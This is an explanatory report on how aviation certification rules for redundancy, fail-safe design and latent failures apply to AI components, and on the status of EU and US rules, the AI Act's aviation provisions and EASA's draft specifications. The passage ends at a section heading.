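# Redundancy, fail-safe design and human override in the certification of AI-based aviation automation

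## What does aviation certification require of any system that can fail?

Aviation certification is the process in which a public authority examines the design of an aircraft, or a change to that design, and decides whether it may enter service. The process assumes that parts will fail, however well made, and requires the aircraft to survive when they do. Most of the rules set out which failures the aircraft must survive, how rare the remaining ones must be, and what a manufacturer must show to demonstrate both.

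Manufacturers and air traffic services now want to add artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists help for pilots, help for air traffic controllers, drone operations and predictive maintenance among the uses that developers are exploring. The first principle in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is to apply existing safety requirements and methods to AI except where they prove inadequate. An AI component therefore first has to satisfy rules that regulators wrote with hydraulic pumps, wiring and ordinary software in mind.

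### Who approves an aircraft, and what the approval covers

In the United States, the FAA writes the safety rules, approves designs and runs air traffic control. In the European Union, EASA approves aircraft designs, while the national authorities of the member states issue each aircraft's airworthiness certificate and oversee most airlines. Other countries that build aircraft, such as Brazil and Canada, have their own certifying authorities.

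An organisation seeking approval for a new aircraft model, called the applicant, asks for a type certificate, which covers the design and the maintenance tasks on which the design's safety depends. The applicant does the safety analysis, and the authority decides whether it shows compliance. Approval does not cover later additions. According to the FAA roadmap, an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before it can carry AI.

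The American rules for large aeroplanes are in part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), and the European rules are in EASA's Certification Specifications, CS-25. A manufacturer that wants both American and European approval has to satisfy both sets of rules, so the two authorities try to keep the texts close. The most relevant paragraph is numbered 25.1309 in both. It applies to almost any equipment or system on the aeroplane, whether or not another rule requires it to be installed. A few cases, including jammed flight controls and engine rotors that burst through their casing, fall outside its main tests because they have their own rules.

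### Severity and probability

Work under 25.1309 begins with a functional hazard assessment. The applicant lists what each system does and asks what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong. Each answer is a failure condition, meaning the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and its occupants. At the level of the whole aeroplane, the list does not depend on how engineers implement the function, so the method can cover a neural network as easily as a gearbox. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be very complicated, but its potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

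The applicant then sorts the failure conditions by severity, and severity fixes how often each may occur.

| Severity | Effect | Permitted frequency | Guideline per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less; no calculation needed |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
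| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The binding rule uses the words in the third column but none of the numbers in the fourth. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised 25.1309, defines an extremely improbable failure condition as one that is not expected to occur in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the guidance, which has no legal force and describes one acceptable way of complying. The figure is an average, calculated by dividing the predicted number of occurrences over the life of the fleet by the fleet's total flying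 hours. For a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives 0.06 expected occurrences over the life of the fleet.

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a rough calculation. On the usual account, they took a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, and divided the resulting 10⁻⁷ equally among a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane, a number they guessed. Because data on component failures are seldom exact, a result within a factor of three can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ under FAA guidance. A calculation alone is generally not enough, and the applicant must also justify its data and assumptions and support the result with engineering judgment.

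### The ban on single failures

A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, and it must also not result from a single failure. The training company Sassofia (2024) paraphrases the European paragraph in the same terms. A low calculated probability cannot satisfy the second requirement. Under the FAA guidance, the applicant must assume that any one element, component or connection can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". A valve that fails once in a trillion hours is still an unacceptable single point of failure if its failure alone brings down the aeroplane.

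Under the guidance, a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of each other. Two computers that share a power supply can fail this way, as can two systems that read the same sensor or two pumps that a mechanic has assembled wrongly in the same way. An event or error that defeats several supposedly independent elements together is called a common cause. The guidance calls for the applicant to look for common causes among fires, fluid leaks, excess voltage, mistaken requirements, and errors in design, manufacture and maintenance.

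There are narrow exceptions. An applicant may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but the guidance forbids using probabilities to reach that conclusion. A single failure that is catastrophic only in combination with an outside condition is also generally unacceptable, unless that condition is extremely remote or lies outside the normal flight envelope. The standard is lower for some protective systems. For example, a cargo-hold fire system without a duplicate may be acceptable because its loss does harm only if there is also a fire. In that case, the guidance treats the loss of protection as a major failure condition.

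### Fail-safe design, with three computers

In a fail-safe design, no single failure, and no probable combination of failures, prevents continued safe flight and landing. The FAA guidance lists eleven techniques for achieving this. Some make failures rarer, such as built-in quality with life limits on parts, proven reliability, and safety margins for unforeseen conditions. Others keep a function going or stop damage from spreading. These are redundancy (more than one independent means of performing a function), isolation of one system from another, limits on the effects of a failure, and a designed path that directs those effects somewhere harmless. Another technique is tolerance of foreseeable errors by the people who design, build, fly and maintain the aeroplane. The remaining three depend on somebody noticing a problem, and they are warnings to the crew, crew procedures, and parts whose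 condition a mechanic can check. According to the guidance, a design usually needs two or more of these techniques.

Regulations support the techniques that rely on the crew. Paragraph 25.1309(c) requires the aeroplane to inform the crew of unsafe conditions in time for them to act. The European paragraph CS 25.1302, published with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene. Separate rules cover overriding an autopilot.

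A triplex flight control computer combines several of these techniques. Three computers read the pilot's commands and the aircraft's motion, and each calculates where a control surface should move. A voting device passes on the middle value, so one extreme value has no effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that each computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and the flight lasts one hour. The vote goes wrong when two computers fail on the same flight. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is thirty times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

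The designers therefore add self-checks that switch off a faulty computer, and make sure one working computer can fly the aeroplane alone. If the self-checks catch every fault, control is lost only if all three computers fail, and the probability of losing control falls to 10⁻¹².

That margin depends on the three computers failing independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that strikes all three at once, such as overheating in a shared equipment bay, the probability of losing all three is at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. Adding a fourth or fifth computer to the same bay would hardly reduce that probability. The ban on single failures would rule out the design regardless of this calculation. It also applies to the voting device, to the power supply and to any sensor that all three computers share.

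### Failures that nobody has noticed

The sum also assumed that all three computers were working at take-off. A latent failure is one that is neither detected nor announced by an alert when it happens. A backup may be broken for months without the crew knowing until they need it. The FAA revised 25.1309 in 2024, largely because of such failures, and the revision took effect on 26 September. The earlier rules did not prevent certification of an aeroplane in which a latent failure plus one more failure could cause a hazardous or catastrophic accident. EASA had adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

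Suppose a system has a working element and a backup. If λ is the working element's hourly failure rate and q is the probability that the backup has already failed, the catastrophic combination occurs at a rate of about q × λ per hour. This rate must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, so if q is 1/1000, λ can be at most 10⁻⁶. Because a backup's failure can stay hidden until the next check, q is roughly the backup's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours needs a check at least every 100 hours to keep q at 1/1000.

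The revised rule adds conditions that the product alone would not impose. The applicant must first eliminate significant latent failures (those that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome) as far as practical, and otherwise minimise the time they stay hidden. Where two failures suffice for catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, it must show three further things:

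- more fault tolerance would be impractical;
- once any single latent failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe is remote, on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

A design with q at 10⁻⁶ and λ at 10⁻⁴ has a product of 10⁻¹⁰, well within the overall limit. But on the rare aeroplane whose backup has failed, one more ordinary failure would be catastrophic. The chance of that failure would be one in 10,000 every hour, and nobody on board would know the backup was gone. The second condition excludes this design. The overall limit still applies alongside the two numerical caps, because a design exactly at both caps has a product of 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

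In 2022 the FAA had proposed a stricter rule, which would have applied a 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure where this was practical. The avionics maker Garmin objected that this would burden applicants even where a catastrophe required four or five failures together, and the FAA moved the general limit into its guidance. The American rule still differs slightly from the European text. It exempts a latent failure from the duty to eliminate or minimise it if, assuming that failure has already happened, the system still meets the probability limits and the single-failure ban. It also uses the term "fault tolerance" where EASA uses "redundancy", because the FAA thought "redundancy" could be read as requiring a particular design.

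### Why software has a grade and no failure rate

Pumps and circuit boards wear out or break at rates engineers can measure, but a program gives wrong commands because of mistakes made during development. Every copy of the program contains the same mistake, which appears whenever particular inputs trigger it. Three flight control computers running the same program on the same inputs will therefore make the same mistake at the same time, and a vote among their outputs will not detect it.

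The FAA guidance distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or a wrong action by crew or maintenance staff. Errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves, and the hourly probabilities in the table do not measure errors.

Testing cannot fill the gap, because a complex system has too many possible states to test, or states that engineers cannot even list. Running the program for a long time does not help much either. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would need about three billion hours of representative operation without a failure, which would take one machine some 340,000 years.

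Regulators assess how a system was developed through development assurance, a set of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous those activities must be. DAL A corresponds to catastrophic failure conditions, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor, and E to those with no safety effect. The level depends on the system's architecture and the severity of its failure conditions, which the hazard assessment establishes. ARP4754 defines what each level requires for systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Under DO-178C, for example, tests at level C must exercise every statement in the program. At level A, the developer must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

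A development assurance level (DAL) describes how carefully developers worked. Nobody has a formula that converts level A into a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so safety assessments calculate probabilities for hardware and rely on the DAL for software. The acceptable level also varies with the kind of aircraft. The FAA roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate for small drones, even for a system that could lead to loss of control.

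In ordinary software, a developer can trace each piece of the program back to a requirement. In a neural network, the lowest-level "requirements" are thousands of learned weights, and the FAA concedes that no one can trace these to higher-level requirements. It concludes that the hazard assessment can still assign a DAL to an AI component, but that existing software and hardware guidance is inadequate for showing that the component meets it. EASA has capped the level it will accept for AI.

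### What counts as AI

EASA defines AI very broadly. Its Concept Paper on machine learning, Issue 02, follows the wording proposed for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which defines AI as technology that, for objectives set by humans, can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. This includes hand-written logical rules and statistical methods as well as machine learning. In practice, EASA limits the paper's guidance to machine learning, which is what most applicants propose. An AI component, which EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, is a part of a system that contains a trained model or another AI technique.

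Whether an AI model stays fixed or keeps changing in service is the important distinction for certification. The FAA calls fixed models "learned" AI. Developers train them offline, freeze them, and submit the frozen version for approval. They may collect data in service and train a better version, but that version must pass the safety process again before installation. "Learning" AI continues to adapt while it operates, so no authority can examine each version, and a system that was safe on delivery may get worse. The FAA expects current performance-based rules to be adequate for frozen models, but it regards learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations.

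Freezing a model makes it resemble ordinary software, including in how it fails. Its errors are already present at delivery, and identical copies will give the same wrong answer to the same input.

EASA also classifies AI by the role it leaves to the human. The four levels below come from EASA's summary of its 2023 AI Roadmap 2.0.

| Level | Relationship between the AI and the human user |
|---|---|
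| 0: non-decisional information automation | The AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | The AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | The AI takes decisions or actions automatically, under human oversight |
| 3: advanced automation | The AI operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

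These levels are easy to confuse with DALs, but they measure something different. A Level 1 tool that only advises a pilot could still contribute to a catastrophe if its advice is wrong at a critical moment, while a Level 3 tool could perform a trivial function.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which developers intend an AI component to work. For a camera system that finds the runway, the ODD might be paved runways in daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility and a normal approach angle. Conventional equipment also has stated limits, but they matter more for a trained model because its performance depends on how well its training data covered those conditions.

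The older rule requires that essential equipment, and any equipment whose malfunction would reduce safety, work under all the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions. Under FAA guidance, an applicant calculating a failure probability should usually treat a condition for which the aeroplane is designed as certain to occur, though an appendix allows lower probabilities for some conditions. If the aeroplane is allowed to land in fog and its camera system does not work in fog, the applicant generally cannot argue that fog is rare. The applicant must widen the system's operational design domain, restrict the aeroplane's operation, or provide something else that takes over in fog.

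## Which rules apply to AI in aviation, and which are still drafts?

In September 2026 neither EASA nor the FAA had detailed, binding rules written for AI components. Applicants proposing one worked under the existing rules, including 25.1309, plus any extra conditions the authority set for their project. Both authorities have published a good deal about AI, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, describes these documents as initial guidance for future certification.

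### What binds an applicant now

European aviation law starts with the Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, in which the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments set out essential safety requirements. The European Commission adds detail through regulations such as No 748/2012, which governs how designs are approved. EASA writes the most detailed texts: guidance, acceptable means of compliance, and certification specifications such as CS-25. These texts are not law by themselves, but CS-25 becomes binding on a project when EASA includes it in the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet.

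American law has fewer steps, because part 25 itself binds the applicant.

Where these rules do not fit a neural network, both authorities can prescribe special conditions. The FAA does so under 14 CFR 21.16 when a design has a novel or unusual feature that existing standards do not adequately cover. The special condition must give a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, and it applies only to that design. EASA has a matching power under Regulation 748/2012. The FAA and the applicant settle finer questions in a running series of issue papers, each containing the technical problem, both sides' positions and the conclusion. EASA's equivalent is the certification review item.

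EASA has been handling AI in this way. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, described several AI certification projects, including updates to special conditions for CS-25 and a traffic detection system that EASA might certify early in 2026. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to certify runway overrun warning systems first and traffic detection later. These are forecasts, and neither source reports an approval.

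Which rules apply also depends on the date of application. For a new large aeroplane, both authorities generally base certification on the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied, and keep that basis fixed for five years. A manufacturer that applied in late 2026 would therefore not automatically have to meet AI specifications that EASA adopted in, say, 2028. EASA could still impose similar requirements through a special condition, and it would probably draw them from its published drafts, so applicants have a practical reason to read those drafts even though they have no legal force.

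### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many that serve as safety components of products with their own EU safety laws. Annex I of the Act lists those laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the Act applies alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, which includes the Basic Regulation, nearly all of the Act falls away. A handful of articles remain, and the one for civil aviation is Article 108. (The entry in Section B names only unmanned aircraft, but Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation's provisions on airworthiness and air traffic management as well as those on drones.)

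Article 108 adds paragraphs to the Basic Regulation that instruct the Commission, but it creates no duty for manufacturers. The first paragraph, reproduced on the website *EU AI Act*, goes into Article 17, under which the Commission adopts airworthiness rules. When the Commission uses that power for AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". That section covers risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

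The AI Act's requirements become binding on an aircraft only once the Commission has written a version of them into an aviation regulation. Because the requirements need only be "taken into account", the Commission can also adapt them. The reason, given in Recital 49 of the Act, is that the Commission should respect the technical character of each sector and not interfere with its existing authorities and approval procedures.

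### Human oversight and robustness

Two of the requirements directly concern fail-safe design. Article 14 requires developers to build a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

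The requirement to halt safely fits a factory robot better than an aeroplane, because a robot is usually safe once it stops moving, while an aeroplane in flight has to be kept flying. Switching off an AI component that controls the flight path is therefore safe only when a fallback is ready to take over. For a tool that only advises the crew, it may be enough for the screen to go blank. An aviation version of Article 14 has to cover both cases.

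Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. It allows, but does not require, developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 25.1309 is stricter because it rules out any design in which a single failure is catastrophic. Article 15 goes further than 25.1309 on other subjects, such as poisoned training data, inputs that attackers design to cause model errors, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

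### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also amends the Basic Regulation and the Machinery Regulation. According to the recitals, delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies meant to assess compliance made the Act more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

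According to the European Commission's proposal for the amendment, the AI Act's high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives a delay of 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which moves their start date to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for the products covered by Annex I, which moves theirs to 2 August 2028.

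Aircraft manufacturers do not have to do anything by either date, because the duties do not apply to them directly. For machinery, by contrast, the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and that a recital sets 2 August 2028 as the date for them to apply. The commentary describes the aviation change as narrower, a technical correction to the existing duty to take the requirements into account.

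The December 2027 date could still affect aviation through training. Annex III includes AI that evaluates learning outcomes in vocational training, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the assessment of training performance among aviation's uses for AI. A flight school that graded its students with such a tool might fall under the AI Act directly.

The amendment narrows the definition of "safety component", which may matter more for aircraft because Article 108 covers only AI systems that are safety components. Under recital 7, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience do not.

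Suppose a company sells a cockpit tool that sorts incoming messages, and describes it as a convenience. If the tool hides an urgent message among routine ones, the crew's workload rises and safety margins shrink. 25.1309 classifies the failure by that effect, however the company describes the tool. The test in recital 7, however, starts from the declared purpose. On that test alone, the tool would need ordinary certification but would fall outside the systems for which the Commission must consider Articles 14 and 15.

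### EASA's draft specifications

EASA is preparing the aviation version of the AI Act's requirements in a rulemaking task numbered RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts:

- a regulatory framework that responds to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act;
- generic means of compliance and guidance to go with it;
- changes to the existing rules in the areas that Article 108 covers;
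- changes to the rules in other areas, such as aerodromes.

EASA intends to amend seventeen rules, on subjects from initial airworthiness and pilot licensing to air traffic management and ground handling. It also intends to amend all the related certification specifications.

The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications are deliberately generic. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory affairs team of the simulator maker CAE calls them high-level and technology-neutral, in contrast to amendments to a single sector's rules. According to AVweb, the specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2 in EASA's classification).

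EASA told Halldale that how much an applicant must do under the proposal depends on how much authority the AI system has and how serious the effect on safety would be if it went wrong. The applicant must also define the system's operational domain and assess its risks before seeking authorisation. CAE reads the proposal as requiring that assessment to cover both traditional system failures and new hazards specific to AI.

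EASA built the specifications from its earlier concept papers. Waller's slides link the ethics objectives to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. They also move over-reliance, or trusting a system too much, from ethics to human factors. That seems the right place for it, because a pilot who over-relies on a system may not override it in time.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and that it prevents safety-related systems from learning in operation. The FAA has likewise left learning in operation to research.

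The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of this approach. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems "operational authority, even limited", where safety is critical. The objection therefore applies to Level 2, where the AI takes some decisions itself. The association also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as any other system. These two demands are in tension, because authorities have long certified autopilots that move the controls without the pilot approving each movement. The association could answer that an autopilot carries out a mode the pilot has selected, whereas an AI system might choose the mode, but a generic text cannot settle that question for every function.

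AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA had opened the consultation for three months, but according to AVweb, comments did not close until March 2026. On 10 September 2026, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments.

A second proposal will connect the generic specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, but had not issued it as of September. Without it, an aircraft manufacturer would be unsure which existing requirement made the specifications apply, even if the first proposal were adopted. The second proposal needs its own consultation, and any change to a Commission regulation then needs an opinion from EASA and adoption by the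 Commission.

### The concept papers

EASA's concept papers are further from law than the proposal. They are technical guidance in which EASA develops its ideas before rulemaking. One of these ideas is learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model and its data. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and rulemaking task RMT.0742 builds on it.

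EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds guidance for Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. NPA 2025-07 covers AI only up to Level 2, so no proposed rule yet supports the Level 3 guidance.

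Developers are already building AI tools before the final texts are published. AVweb reported from EASA's AI conference in September 2026 that the agency had picked ten finalists from fifty AI systems for a competition. One finalist, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is a cockpit tool that helps a crew compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot. Another helps engineers with certification paperwork and is not used in flight. For such office tools, EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation directors that the regulatory burden should depend on how much people rely on the output. If somebody fully and independently checks the output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

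### The American approach

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act, and the FAA has so far relied on its existing powers. Its 2024 roadmap imposes no requirements on applicants. The roadmap puts existing requirements first and commits the FAA to introducing AI in small steps and using standards that industry groups agree on. The FAA also warns against personifying AI. It considers an AI component a tool, with responsibility remaining with the people who design and use it.

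In slides for an advisory committee, the FAA (2024) also acknowledged that current practices do not support the probabilistic nature of AI. The slides outline a certification framework for AI software and services in aircraft, air traffic management and uncrewed aviation, including human factors and the behaviour of AI within larger systems. This gap is compatible with the principle of using existing rules, because the rule on failure conditions still applies and only an accepted method of showing compliance is missing.

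Until such a method exists, the FAA and the applicant have to agree on one for each project and write it down in issue papers. This lets an applicant use a method that fits its product without waiting for a general rule. But the FAA does not generally publish issue papers, which often contain trade secrets, so the next company may have to work out the same method again.

### The standard both authorities need

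The missing method may come from industry. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, is writing guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is meant to do for trained models roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) cite the loss of traceability as one reason the committee thinks a new document is necessary. They add that present methods assume that people design software from engineering knowledge and that other people can read and audit the design, whereas machine learning derives the behaviour from data. The committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024. Its target date for the main guidelines has changed, and as of August 2025 it was June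 2026.

After publication, the guidelines would become a means of compliance only if an authority recognised them, as the FAA did for DO-178C in an advisory circular and EASA did in its own guidance. Even then, an applicant could propose another method.

### Britain and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the Basic Regulation in its own law when it left the EU. The AI Act, including Article 108, came later, so it does not apply there. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has published AI strategy papers based on five principles, including safety and robustness, transparency, and accountability. Aircraft designs must still meet the existing certification rules.

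Canada also relies on its existing rules, including its own paragraph 525.1309. Its government proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### How different are the European and American approaches?

The EU and US approaches differ greatly in form. The EU has a general law on AI, which obliges the Commission to consider a fixed list of requirements, and EASA is writing one framework for every part of aviation. Manufacturers can see the likely demands early, and pilots' associations can object to them in public. However, EASA may settle its categories before it has much experience of AI in service, and applicants may spend years with drafts they cannot rely on. The FAA can learn from each project before it writes a general rule, but the first companies to apply have less certainty about what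 it will require.

EASA and the FAA differ much less on redundancy and fail-safe design in 2026. Both apply 25.1309, write special conditions for novel features, expect frozen models, want to begin with less critical uses and need an accepted assurance method. In content, they differ most on ethics. EASA's draft covers matters such as bias and the loss of human skills, partly because the AI Act requires it, while the FAA's roadmap keeps to safety. EASA told the Asian and Pacific directors that it was not suggesting others should copy one regulatory model unchanged.

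| Instrument | Legal force for an applicant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1309 (US) | Binding | In force, with the 2024 revision |
| CS 25.1309 (EU) | Binding once in a project's certification basis | In use |
| Special conditions (EU and US) | Binding on one project | Authorities write them case by case |
| Issue papers and certification review items | No general force; they document agreements on one project | In use |
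| AI Act, Article 108 | None directly; instructs the Commission | Adopted 2024; technical correction in 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | None directly for aircraft; the Commission must take them into account | High-risk duties elsewhere start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| NPA 2025-07 (EU) | None; draft | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses pending in September 2026 |
| Second NPA (EU) | None | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
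| Concept Paper Issue 02 (EU) | None; guidance | Published March 2024 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 (EU) | None; draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| FAA roadmap (US) | None; plan | Published 2024 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | None; an authority would first have to recognise it | In preparation in August 2025, with June 2026 as the target |

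## May an AI component be a single point of failure?

An AI component may be the only means of performing a function if its failure would do limited harm. EASA's current guidance sets the limit at a major failure condition, which corresponds to development assurance level (DAL) C. A single AI channel whose failure would be catastrophic is not acceptable, because paragraph 25.1309 bans catastrophic single failures and EASA does not yet accept AI at the assurance level such a function needs.

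Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace tool that suggests an altitude to the pilot, is an example of an AI component whose failure would do little harm. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the tool, which uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because it only gives advice, which puts it at level D, and they agreed in an issue paper on how to show compliance. The network can be a single point of failure for the suggestion because the pilot can ignore a poor one.

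### A camera that finds the runway

A harder case is a function that lines an aircraft up with the runway. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network finds the corners of the runway in each image, and ordinary software calculates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The FAA and the company Daedalean flight-tested such a system on small aircraft, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), and it can send its guidance to either the pilot or the autopilot.

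Suppose that the autopilot follows this guidance down to the runway in fog. The hazard assessment would then list at least two failure conditions:

- The guidance stops and a warning sounds. The crew can climb away and try again, so the analyst might rate the condition as major.
- The guidance is wrong and nobody notices. The aircraft may touch down beside the runway, which is catastrophic.

The "major" rating assumes that the crew reacts correctly and in time. A similar assumption proved wrong in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

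The ratings depend on how the aircraft uses the network. If the same network only drew a centreline on a display in clear weather, the pilot could see the runway and disregard a bad line, and an unnoticed error might be rated no worse than major. A developer therefore cannot assign a model an assurance level until somebody has decided what the aircraft will use it for.

### Wrong output from working hardware

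A neural network can misguide an aircraft even when nothing has broken. Because of low sun, a network running as delivered on a working computer might place the runway 30 metres too far to the left. Under the FAA guidance, the flaw that training left in the network is an error, and the wrong position in flight is a failure, because the definition of failure includes malfunction as well as loss of function. The aircraft goes to the same wrong place as it would if a broken receiver had produced the position.

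EASA expects more for a trained model than the development assurance that ordinary software receives. Under Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, the applicant should list the ways the AI component can fail and how each failure can be detected. Where the safety assessment needs a probability, the applicant should estimate it conservatively from the model's measured performance.

EASA concedes that relating such statistics to a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. One problem is that the measured errors are averages. A network that errs in one image in 10,000 on average could make no errors on 99 approaches out of 100 and err in one image in 100 on the remaining approach, when the sun is low.

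A failure probability also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates the failure probability of a neural runway detector in a simulator, and counts an image as a failure when the detector misses the runway. A miss leaves the aircraft without guidance from that image. Detecting the runway in the wrong place is more dangerous, but this definition does not count it as a failure.

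### How an assurance level reaches a component

Two industry standards describe the next steps. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, including how to assign assurance levels, and ARP4761A covers the safety analyses behind those assignments.

A function first takes the level that matches its worst failure condition, so runway guidance in fog is level A. Engineers then propose an architecture and look for the smallest combinations of elements whose errors together would cause that failure condition. The standard calls each element in such a combination a member. If one element can cause the failure condition alone, it takes the function's level. If the failure condition requires errors in several independent members, the standard gives the applicant two ways to assign levels to them.

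| Worst failure condition | Only one member | One strong member | Two equal members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, others no lower than C | Two at B, any others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, others no lower than D | Two at C, any others no lower than D |

The lower levels depend on independence. If separate teams build two members from different requirements, the same mistake is less likely to end up in both, so each team may work with somewhat less rigour. The applicant must demonstrate this independence. A supporting member's level must also match the worst effect that its own error could have alone, so a member can be assigned Level C only if that effect would be no worse than major. Splitting a member into smaller pieces does not lower these minimum levels.

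Regulators already tolerate a single point of failure in conventional software, in the sense that one level A program may run in all the computers of a flight control system. The authority may ask for extra evidence that no catastrophic error remains in the program. The ban on single failures does not prevent this arrangement, because regulators treat a programming mistake as an error rather than a failure and rely on development assurance to remove it. An AI component could be treated the same way only if an authority accepted AI at level A.

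### EASA's ceiling

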